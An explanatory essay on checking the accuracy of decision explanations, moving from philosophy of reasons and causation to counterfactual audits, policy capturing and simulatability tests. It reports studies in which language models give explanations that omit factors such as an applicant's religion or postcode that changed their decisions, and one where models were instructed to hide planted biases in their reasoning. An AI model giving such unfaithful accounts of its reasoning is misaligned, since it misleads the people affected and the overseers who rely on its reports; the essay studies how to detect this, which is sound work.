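# Can an agent's explanations of its own decisions be checked for accuracy?

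## What makes an explanation of a decision accurate?

An explanation of a decision is a statement of why a person, institution or AI system made it. It can be a justification, which gives reasons the decision was good or permitted, whether or not those reasons influenced it. It can also be a causal account, which identifies a factor that in fact produced the decision, so that changing the factor would have changed the outcome or its likelihood. The same words often serve as both. But a decision can have an excellent justification that played no part in producing it, and someone who hears only the justification cannot tell whether it did.

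In a hypothetical case, a research foundation asks applicants to keep their budgets under £400,000, and one application asks for £480,000. The foundation's nine-member panel votes seven to two to reject it, and the foundation writes to the applicant that the budget was too high.

### Three questions about one rejection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason, each of which answers a different question about the rejection. Normative reasons favour an action, and they bear on whether the rejection was justified. Motivating reasons are those the agent takes to favour the action and acts on, which here means what the panel members took to be their reason. Explanatory reasons explain the action whether or not the agent ever weighed them, and they tell us what produced the outcome.

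The encyclopedia's example is a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to adopt it. But some members of the government own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Suppose they vote for the tax for that reason. Their motive doesn't make the tax a worse policy. So we can't tell whether an argument for a decision motivated anyone just from the fact that it is a good argument.

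Motivating and explanatory reasons are harder to distinguish. The encyclopedia uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. His motivating reason is her infidelity, which never happened. His belief in her infidelity explains the killing, and so does his jealousy, though he never counts his jealousy as a reason to kill her. Similarly, suppose a member of a grant panel has resented the applicant's old supervisor for years. The resentment may explain her vote even if she never treated it as a consideration.

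Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable but false belief can justify a decision. Suppose the applicant asked for £380,000, but a clerk mistyped the budget as £480,000. Objectivists about reasons hold that justification depends on the facts alone, so the panel's decision was unjustified and at most excusable. Perspectivists hold that justification depends partly on what the decider reasonably believed, so the decision was justified. This disagreement does not affect the causal question, because on either view the belief that the budget was £480,000 may well have led the panel to reject the application.

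### Having a reason and acting on it

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many philosophers before 1963 thought that a person's reasons could not cause anything. That year the philosopher Donald Davidson published the essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), and the view that reasons can be causes became standard.

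For Davidson, a reason consists of an attitude in favour of actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose a panel member votes to reject an application. She wants the foundation to live within its means and believes that rejecting the application will help. She also wants to keep a rival group out of her field and believes that rejection will help with that too. Both reasons make sense of her vote equally well, but she may have voted because of only one of them. Having a reason and acting in line with it is therefore not enough to make it the reason she acted on. Davidson proposes that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her vote.

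If Davidson is right that reasons are causes, people can sincerely give false accounts of their own reasons, as he accepted. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive caused the act, particularly when one is nicer to believe in. Davidson also addressed the objection that causal claims require laws, which nobody has for human conduct. A person who watches a rock go through a window knows that the rock broke it, without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Likewise, one can claim that the budget caused this application to be rejected without knowing any law that predicts how grant panels decide.

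Those who deny that reasons are causes need another way to identify the reason an agent acted on. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, finds two in the older literature. For Elizabeth Anscombe, it is the reason the agent knows, without having to observe herself, to be her reason for what she is doing. Self-deception is a problem for this account. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to a friend in difficulty and sincerely thinks he is helping, when what he wants is to look generous. Georg Henrik von Wright's account handles this case better. On his view, the reason an agent acted on is the one that makes most sense of the action, given how the agent understands it and what else is known of the agent's character and life. If friends eventually persuade Adrian that he wanted to look generous, he has connected the gift to his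 motives in a new way, rather than discovered a hidden cause. The new explanation is better because it fits more of the facts about him. An accurate explanation would then be the one that fits best, and there would be no further event inside the agent for it to match.

Other critics of Davidson explain actions by the agent's goals. A review of *Free Will and Action Explanation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the version defended by the philosopher Scott Sehon, on which an agent pursuing a goal would, other things equal, have acted differently if the goal had required it. The reviewer gives the counterexample of Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Joe could still have done it to annoy his wife this time, even if he would also have done it with her out shopping, which seems to suggest that his goal was to scare the cat.

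Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, concedes that such critics have met Davidson's original challenge, but poses a new one, which is to explain why people mostly do what they have reason to do. This looks like an enormous coincidence if reasons have no influence on actions. The argument shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the dispute, and Capraru doesn't claim that it does. Hutto's objection in *A cause for concern* (1999) matters more in practice. He argues that calling reasons causes doesn't explain how we determine which reason someone acted on.

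Hutto seems right about that, which is why a definition of a causal account needs to include a test. The dispute itself matters less here than one might expect. Von Wright lets evidence from the rest of a person's life overrule what the person reports, and Sehon relies on what the agent would have done in different circumstances, so neither treats a stated reason as proof of itself. Also, much of what sways a panel is not a reason under any theory. If applications read late in the afternoon do worse, for example, the causal account should include the time of day.

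### Changing one factor and holding the rest fixed

On the usual modern definition of a cause, if the budget caused the rejection, then changing only the budget should change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Low air pressure brings storms and also moves the needle, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring a storm. Similarly, large budgets might go with rejection only because expensive projects tend to involve a kind of research the panel dislikes. Comparing low-budget and high-budget applications would not show whether the panel was reacting to the budget or the research.

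An intervention would separate them. This is a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the factor changed. The encyclopedia's example of a change that isn't surgical is giving patients a drug that does nothing, when the act of giving it helps them through a placebo effect. The panel's equivalent would be an applicant who phones to announce a budget cut and wins the members over by being obliging. A clean intervention gives the panel the same application with one number changed. Rerunning the decision this way is a counterfactual test.

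The simplest version is what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, shows where this test fails, using equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Let B be 1 if the budget is over the limit, M be 1 if the methods are weak, and R be 1 if the panel rejects the application. If either fault is enough for rejection, then R = max(B, M). When the application has both faults, changing only B to 0 leaves R at 1 because the methods are still weak, and changing only M to 0 leaves R at 1 because the budget is still over the limit. Neither fault passes the but-for test, so under that test the rejection appears to have no cause.

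The same puzzle arises with votes. The panel rejected the application seven to two. If any one of the seven had voted the other way, the panel would still have rejected it six to three, so by the but-for test no member's vote caused the rejection.

Halpern describes a repair, developed with Judea Pearl, that looks for dependence under some altered background. If the methods had been sound, the outcome would have depended on the budget, so the budget counts as a cause. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor. The degree is zero if the factor is not a cause. In the seven to two vote, two other members must switch before the count is five to four and each remaining vote against is decisive, so each vote against has a degree of responsibility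 of 1/3.

| Situation | Other changes needed (N) | Degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote against, in a 5–4 rejection | 0 | 1 |
| One vote against, in a 7–2 rejection | 2 | 1/3 |
| One vote against, in a 9–0 rejection | 4 | 1/5 |
| One of two faults, both needed for rejection | 0 | 1 |
| One of two faults, either enough for rejection | 1 | 1/2 |

These fractions measure how close a factor is to being decisive. They don't have to add up to 1, and seven votes at 1/3 each add up to more than 2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that they match, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility. They also depend on which variables the model includes. If a model of the panel has no variable for the applicant's university, it cannot identify the university as a cause, however much it mattered.

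The but-for test also fails in a second case, which is a bigger problem for checking explanations from outside. Suppose the application was also a day late, and the foundation's secretary rejected it before any panel member opened the budget. The lateness caused the rejection, but it fails the but-for test because the panel would have rejected an on-time application for its budget. Philosophers call this preemption. In Halpern's stock example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke treats the two throws alike. To credit Suzy alone, one has to add a variable for whose rock hit. Similarly, suppose someone could change the submission date and the budget at will, but could see only whether the foundation rejected the application. They would get the same results from this process as from one in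 which a single reader checks both and rejects the application for either fault. They would need a record of the steps in between to tell the two processes apart.

Real panels are also less predictable than an equation, and a factor may raise the chance of rejection without guaranteeing it. *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events* (Haghighat and Janzing, 2026) uses a score for such cases, meant for unusual outcomes. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the logarithm of the outcome's probability once someone sets the factor to the logarithm of its probability beforehand. Suppose the panel rejects only one in a hundred of the applications that outside referees rate outstanding, and it rejected this one. If pushing the budget over the limit raises the chance of rejection to one in ten, the budget scores 1/2. If it makes rejection certain, the budget scores 1, and if it changes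 nothing, 0. For a whole cluster of connected events, the paper uses a related score whose parts do add up to 1, with each step scored by how surprising it was given the steps that led into it. This is closer to what people want to know when they ask how much of a decision was due to the budget.

### Rejected rather than what?

The applicant's question, "why did you reject it?", is incomplete. It might mean "why reject it rather than fund it?", which the budget may explain. It might mean "why reject this one rather than the application from the next town?", when that application also asked for £480,000 and was funded. The budget cannot explain that difference because both applications have the same one, so the explanation must be something that differs between them, such as the methods or the name of the university. Or the question might mean "why reject it rather than ask for a smaller budget?",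 and the reason could be a rule against negotiating or a meeting that was running late.

Questions of the form "why this outcome rather than that one?" are contrastive, and their answers depend on the alternative named. The cause must also be compared with an alternative. For example, having a budget of £480,000 rather than £390,000 may have changed the outcome, even though having £480,000 rather than £470,000 did not. Halpern's definition accounts for this by requiring anyone who applies it to specify an alternative value for the factor.

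So the foundation's letter could accurately answer one question but be useless to an applicant who had a different one in mind. It could also mislead the applicant using only true statements, if whoever drafted it picked the comparison that made the budget look decisive.

### Plausible, sincere and faithful

A faithful explanation correctly describes what drove the decision, but an explanation can sound plausible without being faithful. Funders do reject grant applications over their budgets, so a rejection letter that cites the budget is plausible whatever the actual reason was.

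Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, discusses LIME, a program that raises this worry. LIME explains an opaque AI model's output by varying the inputs, recording how the output changes, and fitting a much simpler model to the behaviour around a single case. For a diagnostic system, it might report that the patient has flu because they have a sneeze and a headache but no fatigue. This explanation is easy to follow, but the opaque model did not reach its answer that way, and the simpler model may misdescribe it. Peters quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, so the original would not be needed.

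An explanation can fall well short of Rudin's standard of complete faithfulness and still be correct. The statement "With a budget under £400,000 the panel would have funded it" is either true or false, and it can be true while leaving out nearly everything the nine panel members were thinking. Leaving something out becomes a fault when it hides another sufficient cause. If weak methods would have led the panel to reject the application anyway, a letter that mentions only the budget gives a real cause, but an applicant who cuts the budget and resubmits will be rejected again.

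Someone who gives an unfaithful explanation may or may not know that it is unfaithful. If the chair knows that an old grudge decided the vote and writes "budget" to conceal it, the chair is lying and the stated reason is a pretext. If the members who voted against sincerely think cost moved them when something else did, and have made up the reason without access to the real cause, they are confabulating. The applicant receives the same sentence in both cases. Kietzmann, following von Wright, notes that a liar can be brought to admit the lie and give the explanation he privately accepts. A self-deceived agent has no such explanation ready, and may need long persuasion or even therapy before he sees his own action differently. Putting witnesses under oath therefore does very little about confabulation, though it helps with liars.

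An insincere explanation can also be accurate. A chair may believe the grudge decided the matter and write "budget" as a cover story. If the members actually decided because of the budget, the chair's explanation is accurate by accident.

An explanation can be written before or after a decision. The nine members might fill in score sheets before they vote, or a staff member might write up the reasons two weeks later. The same issue arises with language models, since many write out visible reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An after-the-fact explanation is one that the decider, or someone acting for the decider, produces after the decision. Timing alone does not determine whether an explanation is faithful. The staff member may have copied the reasons from good minutes, and one of the nine may decide to reject an applicant on seeing their name, then fill in low scores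 to match.

The earlier record still has advantages over a letter written two weeks after the decision. It was not written in answer to a complaint, and it may have contributed to the decision, which the letter cannot have done. People also simplify their reasons in hindsight. Davidson remarked that what they later present as the reason was often, at the time, one consideration among many.

Giving a reason after a decision can affect later decisions, though. Peters argues that people who explain themselves often then regulate their conduct to fit what they said. After telling one applicant in the spring round that £480,000 was too much, the panel may feel bound to hold the next applicant to that limit. The stated reason would then help predict the panel's decisions in the autumn round, but the first letter would still be inaccurate. Peters found no such self-regulation in the AI explanation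 systems of 2022.

### What each kind of explanation is good for

An applicant who is considering an appeal needs a justification. It names the standard the foundation claims to have applied, which gives the applicant something to dispute, such as whether the limit covers equipment or whether the clerk mistyped the figure. It also gives an applicant who finds the standard fair a reason to accept the result. A causal account is a poor substitute here. Knowing that one member was tired and another resentful does not show whether the application deserved the money, since the rules may have required a rejection even if a grudge caused it.

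An applicant who is thinking of resubmitting needs the causal account to predict whether a smaller budget would help. The foundation needs it to fix a faulty procedure; if late-afternoon applications are at a disadvantage, rewriting the budget rules will not help them. Anyone looking for bias needs it most of all. Suppose the panel enforces the budget limit against new universities but quietly waives it for old ones. Every rejected applicant from a new university did exceed the limit, so the foundation can truthfully cite the budget in defending each rejection. To detect the bias, someone has to ask what would have happened if the same application, with the same budget, had come from an old university.

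## Which tests can show that an explanation is wrong?

A counterfactual test is easiest to run on software, because an investigator can rerun a program on the same case as many times as needed. The foundation can't easily send its panel the same application twice, once from a new university and once from an old one, because the members would remember it. When nobody can rerun the decision, an investigator can compare the explanation with many past decisions (policy capturing), check whether it helps an observer predict new ones (a simulatability test), or compare it with what the decider wrote down before the outcome (a record test).

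### Changing one feature

Suppose a bank has a language model approve or reject loan applications and write a short explanation of each decision. An auditor suspects that postcodes affect the decisions. She takes 1,000 applications and makes two versions of each, identical except for the postcode, which is from a rich district in one and a poor district in the other. The model decides all 2,000.

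| | Approved with poor postcode | Rejected with poor postcode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved with rich postcode | 620 | 60 |
| Rejected with rich postcode | 20 | 300 |

The model approves 680 files with the rich postcode and 640 with the poor one, a net shift of 4 percentage points.

This could be chance. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so some pairs would flip even if the postcode had no effect. But random flips should go each way about equally often. McNemar's test checks whether they do by comparing the two kinds of flip, and it leaves out the 920 pairs that agree. If b pairs flip one way and c flip the other, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), which here is (60 − 20)²/80 = 20. If the postcode had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20, and would reach 20 less than once in 100,000.

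The 20 flips in the other direction also give a rough estimate of the noise. If a poor postcode never helps anyone, all 20 are random, and chance should also have produced about 20 of the other 60. So the postcode accounts for roughly 40 of the 80 flips, though the counts don't show which 40.

Next the auditor reads the explanations for the 80 flipped pairs. Suppose the model gives the postcode as a reason in 8 of them, or 10%. About half the flips are noise, so faithful explanations would mention the postcode in about half the pairs. Since 10% is far lower, the explanations often omit the postcode when it changed the decision.

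Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this procedure in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). In one loan test, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion moved Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 files. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The researchers call a factor unmentioned if the model cites it in 30% or fewer of those responses. Repeating the applicant's religion doesn't count as a mention, but calling it irrelevant does. The second rule is generous to the model, because if religion flipped the decision and the model calls it irrelevant, that false explanation counts as disclosure.

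An auditor will usually want to test more than one feature. If she tests 100 features that have no effect, about five will have a statistic above 3.84 by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 100 tests, 0.05 becomes 0.0005, and the statistic has to exceed about 12.1. The postcode result still passes. A feature with 30 flips one way and 15 the other has a statistic of 5, which would be significant in a single test but not as one of 100. The correction therefore misses some small, real effects.

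The edits can also mislead. If the auditor changes the postcode but leaves in a house worth £900,000, the file may describe a house that couldn't exist in that district, and the model may be reacting to the mismatch. Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model screen the edits for side effects like this, and it rejected 42% of the candidate features. Some odd combinations still got through, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia in the religion example.

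They also planted biases to measure how often their method misses one. They instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features, and either to hide this in its reasoning or to state it openly. The method caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. This is reassuring about the statistics, but the researchers already had the planted features in mind. In normal use, a language model reads a few dozen files and proposes features to test, and a feature goes untested if neither the model nor a person proposes it.

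McNemar's test can also miss a feature that matters a lot. If a poor postcode hurts 40 applicants and helps 40 others, the statistic is zero. To catch this, the auditor needs to run unchanged files twice and count how many decisions change anyway. If only 10 in 1,000 do, 80 changes are too many to be due to chance, even though they cancel out in the test.

The tests so far look for factors that the explanations omit. An auditor can also test the factors they name. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposes that if a model says certain words were important to its answer, it should not be able to reach that answer once those words are deleted. This is a good check, but an accurate explanation can fail it. As with the application that had both a large budget and weak methods, the remaining text may be enough to produce the same answer. The auditor would have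 to remove the other sufficient causes as well before concluding that the words didn't matter.

### Estimating weights from past decisions

Policy capturing needs no reruns. The investigator collects many cases, records the relevant factors in each, and fits an equation such as:

score = constant + w₁ × methods + w₂ × budget + w₃ × track record + …

Regression finds the weights (the w's) that bring the equation's scores closest to the decider's. The investigator usually puts the factors on a common scale first, so that a weight of 0.4 means twice as much influence as a weight of 0.2. Then she asks the decider how much each factor counted and compares the answers with the fitted weights.

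Suppose a member of the grant panel has scored 200 applications. The table gives the size of each weight, scaled so that each column adds up to 1.

| Factor | Weight she states | Weight fitted to her scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Budget | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Track record | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| University's prestige | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The correlation between the columns measures how well they agree. Both columns average 0.25. The stated weights differ from that average by 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, and the fitted weights by 0.15, −0.15, −0.05 and 0.05. Multiplying the differences in pairs and adding the products gives 0.01. The squared differences in each column add up to 0.05, so the correlation is 0.01/0.05 = 0.20, which is poor. Yet she is exactly right about two of the four factors, and the correlation doesn't show that prestige has the influence she attributes to budget.

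A correlation over so few factors is also unreliable, and it can make an explanation look more accurate than it is. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that someone who relies on only one factor can get a correlation of 1.0 just by naming that factor. They reran their analysis without such people to check that the agreement they had found didn't depend on them.

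Fitting an equation to someone's judgements takes at least five cases per factor, according to a rule of thumb cited in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues, 2018). The researchers asked 28 Irish family doctors to rate 34 versions of an imaginary patient with back pain, varying five factors. For the typical doctor, the fitted equation accounted for 80% of the variation in ratings of how serious the case was now, and 74% of the variation in ratings of the risk of future disability. The unexplained variation could come from the doctor's inconsistency, from consistent responses to something the equation left out, or both.

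In real files, the factors tend to be correlated. If the old universities in the foundation's files always have strong track records and the new ones never do, no regression can separate the effect of prestige from that of track record. When the overlap is partial, the common measures of a factor's importance can disagree. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw regression weight, meaning the expected change in the rating when the factor changes by one unit, because in principle it stays the same at any degree of partial overlap.

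Researchers usually solve this by inventing the cases. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues studied what led family doctors in Plymouth to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. They generated 130 imaginary patients with 13 characteristics, drawn at random so that no two characteristics had a correlation above 0.20. Each doctor marked how likely they were to prescribe for each patient, then rated each characteristic's influence from 0 to 10. The doctors gave diabetes and a family history of heart disease the same median rating, 7. But of the 33 doctors with usable data, 20 were detectably more likely to prescribe for patients with diabetes, and only seven for patients with a family history of heart disease.

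To keep the characteristics independent, Evans and colleagues gave the doctors only each patient's total cholesterol. Doctors would normally look at the balance between two types of cholesterol, but one of those closely tracks the total. None of the doctors objected to the omission. Still, the fitted weights describe how they judged simplified patients on a screen, and applying them to patients in the surgery requires a further assumption.

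Unrecorded factors are worse than correlated ones because nothing in the output reveals them. Suppose a panel takes 10 points off every application from a new university and ignores budgets. New universities submit 80% of the applications that exceed the budget limit and 20% of the ones that don't. Applications over the limit then lose 8 points on average, and the others lose 2. An investigator who has data on budgets but not on universities will find that exceeding the limit lowers a score by 6 points. If the panel says it penalises large budgets, this result appears to confirm a false explanation.

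The equation also assumes that the decider adds things up, and many people don't. Morris and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and found that only 40% were best described as using a full weighted sum. The rest took one or more shortcuts:

| Shortcut | What the decider does |
| --- | --- |
| Single attribute | Decides on one attribute and ignores the others |
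| Equal weights | Counts some attributes equally and ignores the others |
| Better or worse | Notes which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much |

A weighted sum misdescribes the decisions of someone who takes a shortcut. Suppose a panel member rejects any application with weak methods and considers the budget only when the methods are sound. A regression gives the budget a moderate weight for every application, including those she rejected for weak methods. If she correctly says that the budget was irrelevant to one of those, her answer will look wrong when compared with the regression. Morris and colleagues say that earlier research probably misjudged people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone used weighted sums. They also fitted models of the shortcuts, and checked on simulated decision-makers that their method could tell which shortcut was in use.

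*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* compared two kinds of model on judges' bail decisions in two courts. A simple shortcut, based on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, predicted the decisions better than a model that weighed up the relevant information. In other settings the two kinds predict about equally well, so a good fit can't show which one the decider was using. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* states the general limitation that a linear model can predict a doctor's judgements accurately without necessarily showing what the doctor was thinking.

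### Predicting the next decision

A faithful explanation should help people predict what the agent will do next. In a simulatability test, an observer sees a case and the agent's decision on it, then predicts the decision on a similar case, both with and without the explanation. Comparing the two results shows how much the explanation helped, since the observer can often guess correctly from the first decision alone.

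Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer predicts 70% of cases correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. The explanation cut the observer's mistakes from 30 to 21 per 100 predictions. A gain of 1 means the observer made no mistakes with the explanation, and a negative gain means the observer did better without it. When the cases are easy to guess, small changes in accuracy shift the gain a lot. With a starting accuracy of 95%, one extra correct prediction in 100 raises the gain by 0.20.

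An explanation's score depends on which similar cases the observer has to predict. The panel that enforces its budget limit against new universities but waives it for old ones tells a new university in its letter that the budget was too high. Suppose an observer without the letter gets 70% right. If all the test cases are new universities with various budgets, the letter may bring the observer to 100%, for a gain of 1, the highest possible. If the test cases are old universities asking for too much, an observer who trusts the letter will wrongly predict rejections. Accuracy might fall to 40%, for a gain of (0.40 − 0.70)/0.30 = −1.

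Mayne and colleagues drew their test cases from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and chose cases that differed from the original in at most two features. They argue that changing one feature at a time misses the way features combine, and that artificial edits can produce medically impossible patients. Cases that differ too much from the original cause another problem, which they illustrate with an example from earlier research. A model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. An observer can't use this to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill without knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, and that weight has nothing to do with whether the explanation was faithful.

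Real cases also have a drawback, because they keep the correlations of the real world. If the panel dislikes a type of research that tends to be expensive, an observer who has read "the budget was too high" will predict its decisions rather well, even though the explanation is wrong about the cause. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the test with both people and language models as observers, and treats it as a measure of how useful an explanation is. That seems safer than treating it as a measure of accuracy, unless the test cases break up the correlations.

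Another check is to replace a model's explanation with one written by a different model that gave the same answer. When Mayne and colleagues did this, most of the gain remained, though the original explanations did a few points better. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having a sensible account of the answer, whichever model wrote it. Only the remainder could reflect information that only the original model had about itself.

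The highest possible score is also below 1 when a model is inconsistent, because nobody can predict its answers perfectly. If a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time on every case, even an observer who knows all those answers will be right only 90% of the time. From a starting accuracy of 70%, the highest possible gain is then 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. The gain of 0.30 would be about 45% of that maximum.

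The choice of observer also matters. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain themselves. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific predictions that were often false. A bad explanation can lower a strong observer's accuracy more, since that observer would have guessed more of the answers correctly without it.

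### Checking the record

A record test compares the stated reason with notes, drafts, timestamps and intermediate scores from before the outcome. It needs no statistics, but it works only if someone kept the documents and the investigator can get them.

It can also settle the case of the late application, where the counterfactual test fails. Suppose the foundation's log shows that the secretary rejected the application at 9:10 on 3 March, and the file system shows that nobody opened the budget until 5 March. If the letter of 17 March gives the budget as the reason, the timestamps show that the letter is wrong.

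In 2018 and 2019, the Australian government gave out grants for local sports facilities under a programme that had published weighted criteria. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Award of Funding under the Community Sport Infrastructure Program* (2020) and its summary, the agency Sport Australia assessed 2,056 applications against those criteria while the sports minister's office ran a parallel assessment "using other considerations". The minister then awarded 684 grants worth $100 million. The New Daily (2020) reported that she had rejected hundreds of projects Sport Australia recommended, and that her office had earmarked some parliamentary seats as "marginal", meaning the election there would be close.

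The published criteria can't explain this list of winners, because the audit found that the successful applications were not the ones with the best assessments under those criteria. Government Career's *Eligibility issues in PM's electorate* counts 136 emails about the scheme involving the Prime Minister's office. Those emails included four versions of the spreadsheet behind the awards, from February to April 2019. These drafts show the list changing over time. The Department of Health's *FOI 2160*, a later release under freedom-of-information law, includes worksheets listing the applicants.

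The records are much weaker evidence about any one club. A club with a high score in a marginal seat might have won its grant on either assessment. A grant to a club with a low score in a marginal seat is more suspicious, but a note that the seat is marginal proves only that someone in the office knew this and thought it worth writing down. Showing that marginality affected the awards again requires policy capturing, this time by comparing clubs with similar scores in marginal and safe seats.

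Gaps in the record are hard to interpret. The Australian National Audit Office found no records showing that anyone had advised the minister on her legal power to approve the grants. That is a serious failing in the process, but it doesn't show why she chose one club over another. People also leave their worst reasons out of the minutes, and a decision-maker who expects an investigation can write notes that support a preferred explanation. A language model's visible reasoning resembles such a record because it comes before the answer, but it can also omit or misstate the real reasons, so researchers check it with counterfactual tests.

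### One decision or a general policy

The bank's auditor learned something about how the model treats postcodes in general, but the average over 1,000 files doesn't show whether a rejected applicant's own postcode affected the decision in her case.

Someone can rerun her file through a language model, as long as the bank has kept the same version. Karvonen and colleagues investigate single cases this way. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain code that produced random numbers, and it misstated their range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but its results could be higher than "max". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed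 it.

In their wider evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect only if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is 15 points or less. They also exclude behaviour that changes for no apparent reason, such as when a small edit to the prompt changes the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Even so, they treat only the measured effects as established. They expect many of the explanations their system writes from those effects to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause.

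A smaller difference in rejection rates doesn't show whether the postcode decided a particular case. Suppose the model rejects the applicant's file 60% of the time with her real postcode and 50% of the time with a richer one. Her postcode raised the chance of rejection, so it belongs in a causal explanation. But if her postcode never turns a rejection into an approval, only 10 of every 60 rejections, or one in six, would have been approvals with the richer postcode. More reruns would make that fraction more precise, but they wouldn't show whether her rejection was one of those.

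A decision-maker can also describe their general policy accurately but explain a particular decision wrongly. For example, a panel member's stated weights may match her scores across 200 applications even if she rejected one of them out of a grudge, because one odd score in 200 barely changes the regression results. So the record is often the best evidence about a single past decision by people, and sometimes the only evidence.

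### Why failing a test counts for more than passing one

If the bank says that its model never uses postcodes, the auditor's 60 flips against 20 refute that claim. One clear contradiction is enough, even though the explanations make the model's decisions easier to predict and the stated weights for income and debt match the fitted ones.

The contradiction has to be clear. Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. This appears to contradict the stated principle, but each model in the study answered each question only once, so a sceptic could ask to see both versions repeated. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes pure chance a less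 likely explanation.

An explanation also has to rule out some possible test result before a test can refute it. A letter that says "your application was not competitive" is compatible with every outcome of the tests above, so passing them is not evidence that it is accurate.

Passing a test only limits how wrong an explanation can be, and the limit depends on the size of the test. Suppose the auditor's 80 flips had split 48 to 32. The statistic would have been 3.2, below the usual threshold, and the bank might have announced that postcodes had no significant effect. But the shift of 1.6 percentage points could well have been real.

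Even if none of the 1,000 pairs had flipped, the postcode could still affect some decisions. The auditor could be 95% confident only that changing it flips fewer than about 3 decisions in 1,000, because at any higher rate she would probably have seen at least one flip. For n pairs, the limit is roughly 3/n. At a bank with 50,000 applicants a year, postcode could decide the outcome for up to about 150 of them. This estimate assumes that their files resemble the ones she tested, and it doesn't cover the features she didn't change.

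## How accurately do people explain their own choices?

People remember their earlier choices, so psychologists usually run counterfactual tests on groups. They vary one feature of a situation, measure how much it changes what people choose, and ask those people what influenced them.

### The stocking experiment

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the most famous of these tests. The two psychologists laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have affected them.

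Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by looking back at how they made it. These judgments rest on theories that people mostly share with those around them. Suppose someone says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there. On this view, she has asked herself why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that nobody she strongly dislikes was at this one.

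If that is right, a stranger who knows only the outline of the situation should explain the choice about as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. The participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

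The researchers had varied the factors, so they could calculate each one's real effect on the ratings and correlate it with what people reported.

| Rating | Participants' reports and real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

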